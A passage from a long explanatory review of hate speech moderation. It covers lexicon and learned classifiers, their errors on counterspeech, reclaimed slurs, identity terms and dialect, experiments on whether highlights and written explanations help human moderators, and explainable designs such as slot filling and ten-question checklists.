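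All these repairs make the program harder to follow. Ten rules that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and the developer has to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. The highlight also becomes incomplete, because "parasites" now counts partly because there is no "not" before it, and a display can't colour a missing word. A few rules may be worth the added complexity, but with many, the lexicon loses the simplicity that was the main argument for using it.

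### HateCheck

The test set HateCheck, on which GPT-4o did well, contains many pairs like messages A and B. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that systems flag people who quote someone to call them out. The team then wrote 3,901 short test cases covering 18 kinds of hateful message and 11 kinds of harmless message that resemble them. Five annotators checked every case. The team dropped the 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

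The table shows how often two learned models correctly recognised harmless messages as harmless. One is a version of BERT trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, and the other is Perspective, as of December 2020:

| Harmless message | Example | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 27% | 16% |
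| Negates a hateful statement | "No [group] deserves to die" | 13% | 4% |
| Reclaims a slur | "We fought hard for queer rights" | 40% | 28% |
| Praises a group | "I love [group]" | 22% | 54% |
| Insults an unprotected group | "Artists are parasites to our society" | 36% | 63% |
| Swears without attacking anyone | "F*cking hell, what a day" | 99% | 98% |

Both models apparently learned that swearing is often harmless, probably because their training data contained enough examples of it. They hadn't learned the same about slurs or quoted insults. A third system, SiftNinja, did better on most harmless messages, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, including 91 per cent of the hateful cases.

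Today's language models do far better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on the same cases in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95 and 97 per cent, compared with 69 per cent calculated from Perspective's 2020 results. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still misclassified 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to condemn it.

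All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, 24 of which insulted or threatened individuals or unprotected groups, as in "You are human garbage". These errors seem to come more from differing definitions of hate speech than from misreading the message. A lexicon has the same problem because it gives "parasites" the same rating whether the message is about artists or refugees.

These results may overstate how well the models perform. HateCheck's cases are short and clear, and they have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The results are also only for English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword lexicon to two current multilingual models built for moderation. The test measured how well each system ranked hateful cases above similar-looking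 harmless ones. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters they were still close to chance.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Message A uses "horde of parasites" to describe people, and message B mentions the phrase to criticise it. Counterspeech often has to mention hateful language, as do news reports, court documents and victims' accounts of what somebody said to them.

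Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words, so even a list of whole phrases would often match both.

On the replies to hate speech, Perspective's toxicity score had a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and GPT-4 had a rate of 9 per cent. GPT-4's errors were linked to confusing mention with use. A separate test checked whether it mistook the mentions in replies for uses. Across both kinds of reply, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 per cent of those where it had made that mistake and 5 per cent of the others.

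Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 29 per cent of those with quotation marks and 7 per cent of those without, even though quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to recognise. The percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, so this is weak evidence, but the replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language.

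When the team explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, its false positive rate fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. A lexicon classifier can't follow such instructions. Liartis and colleagues address this by having an LLM check each match, but then nobody can redo the calculation by hand.

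Older and smaller models can be very bad at recognising counterspeech that quotes hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the error rates of three open models on HateCheck's examples of such counterspeech: 94 per cent for Llama-3, 85 per cent for Flan-T5 and 77 per cent for Mistral. An operator who replaces a word list with a cheap language model may therefore flag almost as much counterspeech as the list did.

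Ignoring hateful words in every message that seems to quote or criticise them would also be a mistake, because people can pretend to do this in order to spread hate. A post that repeats a racist speech at length and ends with "Terrible, isn't it?" may be sincere criticism or a joke among racists. Even a human reviewer might not be able to tell which without seeing the author's other posts.

### Reclaimed slurs

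Members of a group sometimes adopt a slur against them to express pride or friendship. Their messages can match an insult word for word, so the only difference may be who is speaking to whom. A lexicon that gives the slur a high hate score will flag these messages, even though it is meant to protect the people who wrote them.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, including the n-word. At least five members of the affected community annotated each post, and about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses. The team compared the annotators' majority label with the output of four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below 0. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for conversations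 with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions helped some models and harmed others. ShieldGemma improved the most, with its F1 for reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But it improved by giving lower scores to both reclaimed and derogatory posts, which makes it more likely to miss real insults.

These results may look worse than they are, for two reasons. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. The annotators were also told to suppose the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system normally can't know. Still, current models have some trouble with much easier cases. In Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged eight reclaimed slurs in the cases about Black people, and HateCheck has only 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word.

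There is less evidence for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten of them, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

Developers can mark which listed words people have reclaimed. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* criticises a popular list of bad words for still including "queer" and offers a replacement, ToxicTrig, with three categories: harmless names for minorities, names that may be offensive (including reclaimed slurs), and other offensive words. A reviewer who sees the second category knows to check who is speaking, but a word's category is the same whether the post is an insult or a greeting.

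### Identity terms

A learned model can treat even an ordinary name for a group as a sign of hate. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, investigated why an early version of Jigsaw's classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" occurred in 3 per cent of the toxic training comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If about 9.6 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then

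share of comments with "gay" that were toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The model had learned that comments with "gay" were usually toxic in its data. It had too few harmless examples to learn that the word itself wasn't the reason.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity terms harmlessly to the training data. They then measured the gap between the false positive rate for each of 51 identity terms and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29 per cent, and the model was about as accurate as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

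A lexicon's developer can easily avoid this problem by rating "gay", "Jewish" and similar words 0, but commercial learned models still had it years later. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a 2024 audit of five moderation services. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 partly machine-written statements about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. Learned models also misclassify counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of replies defending Jews but only 1 per cent of those defending migrants.

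In the newest models, the bias seems to have moved from false positives to missed hate. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. Most differences in false positives between groups had disappeared, but two of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

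### Dialect and topic words

Words that are rude in one dialect can be ordinary in another. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 per cent and the second 6 per cent. The team also trained a classifier on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and it labelled 46 per cent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in the English more typical of white Americans.

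Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. When annotators had no information about dialect, they said that 43 per cent of a sample of tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the researchers told them the dialect, the figure fell to 33 per cent. Annotators who rate a lexicon's entries are probably more prone to this error, because they may see a word such as "ass" without a sentence around it or any information about dialect.

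The problem persists in toxic-bert, a widely used public model. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that it scored texts in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as texts in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". An operator who applies the same threshold to everyone would therefore remove harmless posts by Black users more often.

Words for controversial topics cause similar errors. The sentiment dictionaries that De Smedt and colleagues tried gave the wrong scores to neutral South African tweets containing "apartheid". Setting the word's rating to 0 fixes those tweets, but "Bring back apartheid" then also scores 0 unless the developer lists that phrase separately. If the rating is positive, "Apartheid must return" and "Apartheid must never return" get the same score, so the proof applies here too.

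Language models also associate topics with toxicity. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that the models' false positives were most strongly linked to political themes, and that GPT-4 Turbo had sharper stereotypes than less advanced models.

### Does the highlight expose the error?

How well a highlight reveals a mistaken flag depends on whether the word looks like a bad reason:

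| Harmless message | Highlighted word | What the reviewer must notice |
|---|---|---|
| A history of a South African town | "apartheid" | The word names the topic |
| "I saw his ass yesterday" | "ass" | The word is ordinary in this dialect |
| A friendly greeting with a slur | The slur | The author and the reader belong to the group |
| Message B | "horde", "parasites" | The author is criticising the phrase |

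Highlighting helps reviewers most with "apartheid", which is obviously not an insult. It helps less with dialect or a reclaimed slur, because a reviewer from outside the community may take the highlighted word as confirmation that the post is offensive.

The highlight doesn't help a reviewer tell message B from message A, because the proof applies to highlights as well as scores. Only the uncoloured words, "Calling refugees" and "is how it starts", distinguish the two. A careful reviewer will read them, but the colour draws attention to other words, and a hurried reviewer may see "parasites" in red and approve the removal. When the software removes a post without review, no reviewer has a chance to catch the mistake before the post is removed.

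Highlights are more reliably useful to the developer, who can count how often reviewers reject the flags each entry causes. If reviewers reject 90 of 100 flags caused by "apartheid", its rating is probably too high. If they reject 40 of 100 flags caused by "parasites", lowering its rating would clear some counterspeech but also let through more messages like A.

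## Do highlights help people judge posts?

Several research teams have tested how people use highlights like those on messages A and B, mostly by having crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) act as moderators. In these experiments, plain highlights never made people significantly more accurate than no explanation did, but labelled highlights and written explanations sometimes did.

### Plain highlights and accuracy

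Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) came closest to testing lexicon highlights in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They asked 108 crowdworkers to rate the toxicity of a total of 96 Wikipedia comments. Another 480 people then each read 48 of the comments and guessed what share of the raters had found each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

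Some of these 480 people saw only the comment. Others also saw a neural network's guess, words highlighted in red, or both. Full highlights marked every passage behind the network's guess, and partial highlights marked only the most toxic one. Keyword highlights marked words that a simple word-weighting model had learned to treat as toxic in any context, much as a lexicon does.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
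|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Network's guess | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Guess and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Guess and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Guess and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Carton and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. However, all four groups that saw highlights were slightly less accurate than the group that saw only the comment. Full highlights also had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the network.

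The network's accuracy was unusually low here, at 37.5 per cent, because the team had deliberately picked many comments that it got wrong. They wanted to know whether highlights help people overrule a program's mistakes, which is the main reason to have a human reviewer. The highlights didn't help, as people did better when the network was right and worse when it was wrong, whether or not they saw highlights.

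Seeing the network's guess slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, and adding full highlights removed that delay. Carton and colleagues describe this as a lower cognitive burden, although they measured only time. Highlights didn't save significant time compared with seeing just the comment.

Highlights also changed the kind of mistakes people made. On their own, full highlights increased the share of toxic comments that people missed by 7.7 percentage points and reduced the share of harmless comments they judged toxic by 4.6 points. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the flagged posts are hateful. If 140 of 1,000 are, as in the earlier example, reviewers would at those rates miss about 11 more hateful posts and mistake about 40 fewer harmless posts for hateful ones. If half are hateful, they would miss nearly 40 more and make 23 fewer mistakes about harmless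 posts.

A smaller experiment on hate speech also found no clear gain in accuracy from highlights. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, gave 283 crowdworkers twelve tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly. One group saw LIME highlights, another saw a slightly edited version of each tweet that the classifier would not flag, and a third saw no explanation. The team reports no significant difference in accuracy between highlights and no explanation. They report that highlights beat the edited versions, but the average accuracies they give, 47.6 and 46.5 per cent, are too close to match the effect size in the paper, and both are below the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

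### Agreement is not accuracy

*Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues, 2023) did not measure whether highlights help people judge posts, though its results seem to support them. It describes a dashboard that shows moderators a program's suggested label, a heat map of words based on Shapley values, a confidence measure and similar posts. The study had 40 volunteers, 34 of them students, who worked in German or English. Some saw the program's labels in the dashboard. Others saw labels from a person, from the program, or from a person who had revised the program's labels, all without explanations.

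In German, people agreed most often with the labels in the dashboard, in 76 per cent of cases. In English, people agreed most often with the labels that a person had revised, also in 76 per cent of cases. Geleta and colleagues conclude from the German result that explanations improve moderators' decisions.

But agreeing with a program is only good when the program is right. The German classifier was 68 per cent accurate at separating hate from other text. If it did equally well on the posts in the study, people who accepted 76 per cent of its labels must have accepted wrong ones in at least 8 per cent of cases. The dashboard may therefore have encouraged over-reliance, in which people accept a program's output when they should reject it. With 40 volunteers spread over four groups and two languages, the differences could also be due to chance.

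### Speed and strain

Even if highlights don't improve accuracy, they might help moderators get through more posts. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of users' exposure to hateful German tweets if AI chose which tweets the moderators read. Moderating Arabic tweets would take at least ten times as many people, and platforms report having too few moderators to reach high moderation rates.

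The best evidence on speed comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study of 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 under each of three conditions, in varying order. In one condition, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation because it doesn't refer to the post's own words.

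The remaining condition used structured explanations, which mark parts of the post and label the role of each. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the explanation labels "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

Moderators took about 18.1 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, without a significant change in accuracy. At that rate, a moderator could judge about 1,710 posts in eight hours instead of 1,590. Generic explanations had no measurable effect. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations and three became slower. All three had started with structured explanations, so they may have needed time to get used to unfamiliar posts.

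The moderators' preferences matched these results. In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent preferred the structured explanations, and 60 per cent said they had used them consistently. Only 8 per cent had consistently used the generic ones, which most looked at only when in doubt.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a lexicon classifier. Calabrese and colleagues used tags made by people, because the best published program for tagging posts had an F1 of only 53 per cent. A lexicon classifier could colour "parasites" and add the label "dehumanisation", but it couldn't identify immigrants as the target. The study also didn't test highlights without labels, so the time saved could be due to the colours, the labels or both.

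Plain highlights may make the work less upsetting. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to rate six negative feelings, each on a five-point scale, before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points among people without explanations and by 1.7 among those with highlights. But people with highlights also spent longer on the tweets, unlike those in Carton and colleagues' experiment. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool meant to protect moderators in nearly the opposite way, by disguising the target and paraphrasing the offensive words that a highlight would emphasise.

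### Labels and written explanations

Labels may improve accuracy too, at least when they describe what the writer is doing. For *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people through the online job platform Clickworker to judge posts from *Latent Hatred*, the collection of mostly implicit hate. In one condition, a program highlighted passages and tagged the intent behind them, such as a threat or derogation. In others, it highlighted mentions of groups or showed how likely the post was to be hateful. Random versions of each served as controls.

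People were right 79 per cent of the time with intent tags, compared with 67 per cent without highlights and 66 per cent with random ones. Marking the groups raised accuracy only to 68 per cent. People took longer with intent tags, averaging 33 seconds per post compared with 27 without highlights. They took even longer with random highlights, 38 to 40 seconds, perhaps because they tried to make sense of them.

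The 12-point gain is probably larger than moderators would see in practice. The team used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, which leaves out many hard cases. A tag such as "threat" also shows that the classifier has found something hateful, so people may have partly followed its classification. But they did more than copy it, since the classifier was right only 70 per cent of the time. The study is weak evidence about professionals because Carvallo and colleagues describe the participants as Clickworker recruits in the main text but as professional moderators in an appendix.

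Tags still have to attach to words, which is a problem for posts like message C ("They are all the same, and you know what has to be done"). In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) instead gave people a short statement of the stereotype a post implies. For example, one post tells a woman to have a boy carry something because it is too heavy for her, and the statement explains that this implies women are physically weak.

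The team asked 454 crowdworkers to sort 30 posts into four levels, from "allow" to "block". Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic in a subtle way, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The table shows how often people chose the right level:

| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Median seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 10.6 |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 14.6 |
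| Statement by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 15.0 |
| Statement by experts | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 14.9 |

Expert-written statements improved accuracy by more than 7 points on both kinds of hard post. GPT-3.5's statements slightly improved accuracy on subtly toxic posts but slightly reduced it on harmless ones, so people spent over 4 seconds more per post for no overall gain. Yet 77 per cent of the people who read GPT-3.5's statements said these had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, almost the same share as among readers of the expert statements. Moderators' opinions are therefore not a reliable way for operators to find out whether an explanation works.

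Wrong explanations largely accounted for the difference, since GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One of these posts was a joke that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read this explanation, 40 per cent judged the post correctly, compared with 55 per cent of those who had no explanation. This result is the clearest sign of over-reliance in any of these experiments, although it concerns a single post.

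Current models should make fewer such mistakes, and GPT-4 already got eight of the ten right. The expert statements were all correct, so they suggest how much people could gain from better explanations. Even with these statements, people correctly judged just 64 per cent of the subtly toxic posts when the team counted only whether they put a post on the toxic or the harmless side.

### Understanding and steering the program

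Highlights might also teach people how a program works, so that they can later anticipate its mistakes. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 crowdworkers and two programs that distinguish fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. One was BERT, and the other was a linear model, which adds up a learned weight for each word, much as a lexicon classifier can add up ratings. Participants guessed each program's output and then edited the review to reduce the program's confidence, without changing the opinion of the hotel. They practised with highlights and then did the same task without them.

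None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the model's output. Even with the linear model, people who had practised with its actual word weights guessed right 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who hadn't. This suggests that people won't necessarily understand a program just because its arithmetic is simple.

The weights did help people edit reviews to reduce the linear model's confidence, which fell by 8.9 points on average with the weights and 5.9 without them, a difference of borderline significance. For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients made a significant difference once the highlights were removed. The most useful aid for BERT came from a linear model trained to imitate it. People who had practised with that model's word weights and a list of its 20 strongest words for each kind of review reduced BERT's confidence by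 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 without explanations. This suggests that moderators would learn more from reading part of the lexicon than from seeing only the matches in each message.

However, people can know which words a program reacts to without knowing when it is right. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers write rules for when to trust a toxicity model. A typical rule reported a comment if it contained a certain word and the model classified it as toxic. A comparison group wrote keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the word.

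The combined rules were more precise than the model alone on both Reddit comments and the Wikipedia comments it was trained on. They also did better than the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but had no clear advantage over them on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, but its moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

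Highlighting the words behind each prediction didn't improve the rules people wrote. Unfaithful highlights can't have been the cause, because the model made each prediction using only the words it had picked out. Adding a list of the 15 words the model picked most often helped people write rules faster but made the rules less precise on Reddit.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose words such as "fuck", which is often harmless on Reddit. But *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* reports that 59 per cent of people on Reddit chose that word whether they saw the list or only the model's labels. "Shit" and "idiot" fit the explanation better. Both were on the list, and both were among the ten most popular choices of people who saw it, but not of those who saw only labels. Rules based on these two words were less precise than the model alone.

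### Do highlights distract from the sentence?

Hurried reviewers could plausibly judge message B by its red words alone, or assume that an unmarked post such as message C is harmless. None of these experiments tested whether highlights keep people from reading the rest of a post, for example by tracking their eyes.

There is good evidence that highlights influence what people do. In the hotel experiment, people made over 40 per cent of all their edits to the 20 per cent of words that the program had highlighted most strongly. The effect was largest for LIME, where 67 per cent of people's first substitutions replaced one of these words, even though LIME's highlights didn't help them.

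Two teams have suggested that people skip words that aren't highlighted. Carton and colleagues presume this is why people with highlights missed more toxic comments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights reduced discomfort because people could look at the most hateful words without putting them into the context of the sentence. If they are right, highlights make the work easier partly by letting people do less of the reading needed to tell message A from message B.

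However, a reviewer who condemns message B because of its red words makes a false positive, and Carton and colleagues found in an experiment that highlights made false positives less common. People who saw highlights were less likely to accept the network's verdict that a post was toxic, perhaps because a mild word in red looks like a weak reason. They were more likely to accept its verdict that a post was harmless, which came with little or no highlighting.

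The better-supported danger is therefore that people will trust a post with no highlights. This risk matters most when a user reports a post that matched nothing on the list, since every post that a lexicon classifier flags has a highlight. The team didn't select comments that quote hateful language, so highlights could still increase errors on posts like message B.

Professionals may be harder to mislead. In the Snapchat experiment, a tenth of the posts were harmless but had tags that made them look like violations, and another tenth were hateful but had partly wrong tags. The moderators were not significantly less accurate on either kind than without explanations. Some also complained that they still had to read the whole post to understand the highlighted parts.

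### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of lexicon highlights with professional moderators. The professionals in Calabrese and colleagues' study saw tags that people had made. Carton and colleagues did test keyword highlights, but their participants were crowdworkers who were guessing other people's opinions rather than applying a policy. Everyone who saw keyword highlights also saw a prediction from a separate neural network, so the experiment didn't test a tool whose score and highlights come from the same word list.

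The missing experiment would give moderators the same posts with and without lexicon highlights and ask them to apply their usual rules. It should include pairs like messages A and B, as well as reported posts that match nothing on the list. It should also vary the quality of the highlights, since *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) examines whether highlights help, make no difference or do harm depending on their quality. The experiment needn't be large, because 25 moderators judging 800 posts per condition were enough to detect a saving of 1.3 seconds per post at Snapchat.

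## Which explanations go beyond single words?

The words highlighted in red in message A ("A horde of parasites is crossing the border") don't show a moderator whom the writer means or whether the writer believes the comparison. Researchers have designed several kinds of explanation that can. All of them rely on a neural network to interpret the message, so it matters whether the explanation determines the decision or is added afterwards.

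### Slots for the target and the attack

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, turned each rule of a hate speech policy into a form with slots. The rule against dehumanisation has slots for the target, the target's protected characteristic and the dehumanising comparison. Another slot holds any words with which the author rejects the hateful statement. A network fills the slots with words from the post, and a fixed rule then gives the verdict:

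dehumanisation = target AND protected characteristic AND comparison AND NOT rejection

"Immigrants are parasites" fills the three required slots. "Artists are parasites" doesn't, because the policy doesn't protect professions. Here is how a careful annotator might fill the slots for messages A, B ("Calling refugees a horde of parasites is how it starts") and C ("They are all the same, and you know what has to be done"):

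| Slot | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "horde of parasites" | "refugees" | "They" |
| Protected characteristic | "crossing the border" | "refugees" | Empty |
| Attack | "horde of parasites" | "horde of parasites" | "what has to be done" |
| Rejection by the author | Empty | "is how it starts" | Empty |
| Verdict | Dehumanisation | Not hateful | Not hateful |

Messages A and B now get different verdicts, and for the right reason. Message C goes undetected because nothing in it indicates that "they" are asylum seekers. A successor system, *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025), has a marker for attacks with an implicit target. It could then label message C a threat against an unspecified target, so a reviewer would at least know what to look for in the conversation.

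The verdict follows only from the slots. Anyone can check that last step, but not how the network chose the words. The network can even fill a slot with words that aren't in the post. In one test post about "couples", it entered "women" as the target, apparently because so many training posts attacked women.

An operator can also change the rule without retraining the network. The policy behind the 2022 data covers only protected groups, whereas social media companies also forbid threats against other people. When Calabrese and colleagues prepared the same posts for their later experiment with Snapchat's moderators, they used the slots to find threats and insults in posts labelled "not hateful", then relabelled those aimed at people.

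The network was not very accurate. On posts that people had written to fool a classifier, it had an F1 of 75 per cent for telling hateful posts from non-hateful ones, compared with about 80 per cent for an ordinary classifier trained on the same posts. It got every slot right in only 14 per cent of posts. It also did poorly on counterspeech, because people often reject a hateful opinion by insulting whoever holds it, and the network recorded the insult as an attack. Only 40 of the 3,535 posts in the collection had the rejection slot filled, so the network had few examples from which to learn how to handle message B.

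The ordinary classifier's better score hides how much its behaviour varies between training runs. Calabrese and colleagues trained it five times, changing only the random starting point. F1 stayed between 79 and 81 per cent, but the share of HateCheck's friendly sentences about minorities that it correctly cleared ranged from 23 to 76 per cent. Two of these classifiers could get similar test scores after learning quite different criteria for hate. With slots, a developer can see which part of the rule went wrong.

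Newer models still identify the target much more easily than the type of attack. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested six configurations of "decision models", which choose among answers the operator supplies. All six identified the group mentioned in HateCheck's cases with an F1 above 0.92, but none scored above 0.54 at distinguishing threats, dehumanisation and other types of attack in a harder collection. A moderator could therefore usually rely on the "target" part of such an explanation, but should check the rest.

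### Concepts added afterwards or built in

Slots still hold words from the message. Other systems explain a score with concepts such as "threat" or "insult", which may not correspond to any particular word. In *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (2025), Garg, Singh and colleagues started from a finished toxicity classifier and trained a second network to recognise five concepts, including identity attacks. They then estimated how strongly each concept was linked to the toxicity score:

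link = (∇g · ∇f) / |∇g|²

Here f is the toxicity score, g is the score for one concept, and the gradients ∇f and ∇g describe how each score changes with small changes in the numbers that represent the message. The result is positive if changes that raise the concept score also raise the toxicity score. The explanation for message A would probably show a strong link to "identity attack". Message B might well get the same explanation, since the list has no concept for criticising an attack. For message C, the explanation could name "threat" if the second network detects the hint.

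This explanation is added separately, because the classifier never used the concept scores. The second network also had an F1 of only 0.61 for both threats and identity attacks, so an explanation that names "threat" may be wrong about the message as well as about the classifier.

The alternative is a concept bottleneck, a design in which the decision depends on the concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this design to hate speech and counterspeech. A language model describes each message in terms of concepts that people can understand, and a classifier decides from that description.

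### A checklist of ten questions

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, took this idea furthest. They compared definitions of hate speech from international organisations and platforms, and turned the common elements into ten yes-or-no questions. A language model gets each question separately, with a short guide and some examples, and writes a brief justification before answering yes or no. The model is never asked whether the message is hate speech.

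The table paraphrases the questions. The answers are those a sensible reader might give who knows that message C appeared under a news report about asylum seekers:

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it target people for a protected characteristic? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Does it insult them for it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Does it contain slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes? | Yes | Yes | No |
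| 4. Does it dehumanise or demonise a group? | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Does it blame a group for society's problems? | No | No | No |
| 6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights? | No | No | Yes |
| 7. Does it threaten or wish harm, even implicitly? | No | No | Yes |
| 8. Does it directly call for imminent violence? | No | No | No |
| 9. Does the author seriously endorse the message? | Yes | No | Yes |
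| 10. Would a member of the group feel attacked? | Yes | No | Yes |

A decision tree turns the ten answers into a verdict. An algorithm learns from labelled messages which question to use first, which to use next after a yes or a no, and where to stop. The tree scores a message by the share of training messages ending at the same point that were labelled hateful.

Girón and colleagues give example paths through a tree trained on answers from Mistral 24B, a mid-sized open model. Three of these paths show how the tree would treat the messages here. Message A would follow questions 3 (yes), 9 (yes), 7 (no), 4 (yes) and 5 (no), and the tree would flag it with a score of 0.60. Message B would leave that path at question 9. On the branch it would take, the tree cleared a song lyric that contained slurs and a wish for harm, so it would presumably clear message B too.

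Message C would follow questions 3 (no), 7 (yes), 9 (yes), 5 (no) and 4 (no), and the tree would narrowly clear it. It would end up at the same point as a sexual insult aimed at one person. Girón and colleagues say that the checklist rejected the insult partly because it didn't target a group, but question 1, which covers group targeting, isn't on that path. Question 1 has little influence in any of their trees, where the questions about dehumanisation, harm, slurs, endorsement and incitement matter most. They suggest that a yes to one of these usually implies a targeted group anyway. That may be true on average, but the tree gets message C wrong even though all ten answers are right, and a reader can see why from the path.

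The path shows how the classifier actually computed its result from the answers. The brief justifications are less certain explanations, because the language model may not have reached its answers for the reasons it wrote down, but they can still expose a mistake. One post asked opponents of the police who should protect their pride parade if armed, conservative Muslims attacked it. According to the justification for question 6, the post implied that a group should be excluded or removed. That is hard to find in the post, so a moderator who read the justification could reject the answer.

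### Do the questions improve accuracy?

Girón and colleagues tested eight language models on five datasets: HateXplain, HateCheck, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, a small set called ETHOS, and a large one called Measuring Hate Speech. They report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random hateful message higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

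In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist did better than asking the same model directly whether a message was hateful. With Mistral 24B, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck. But the checklist's prompts also contained examples, and its tree was trained on labelled messages from other collections, while the direct question used neither.

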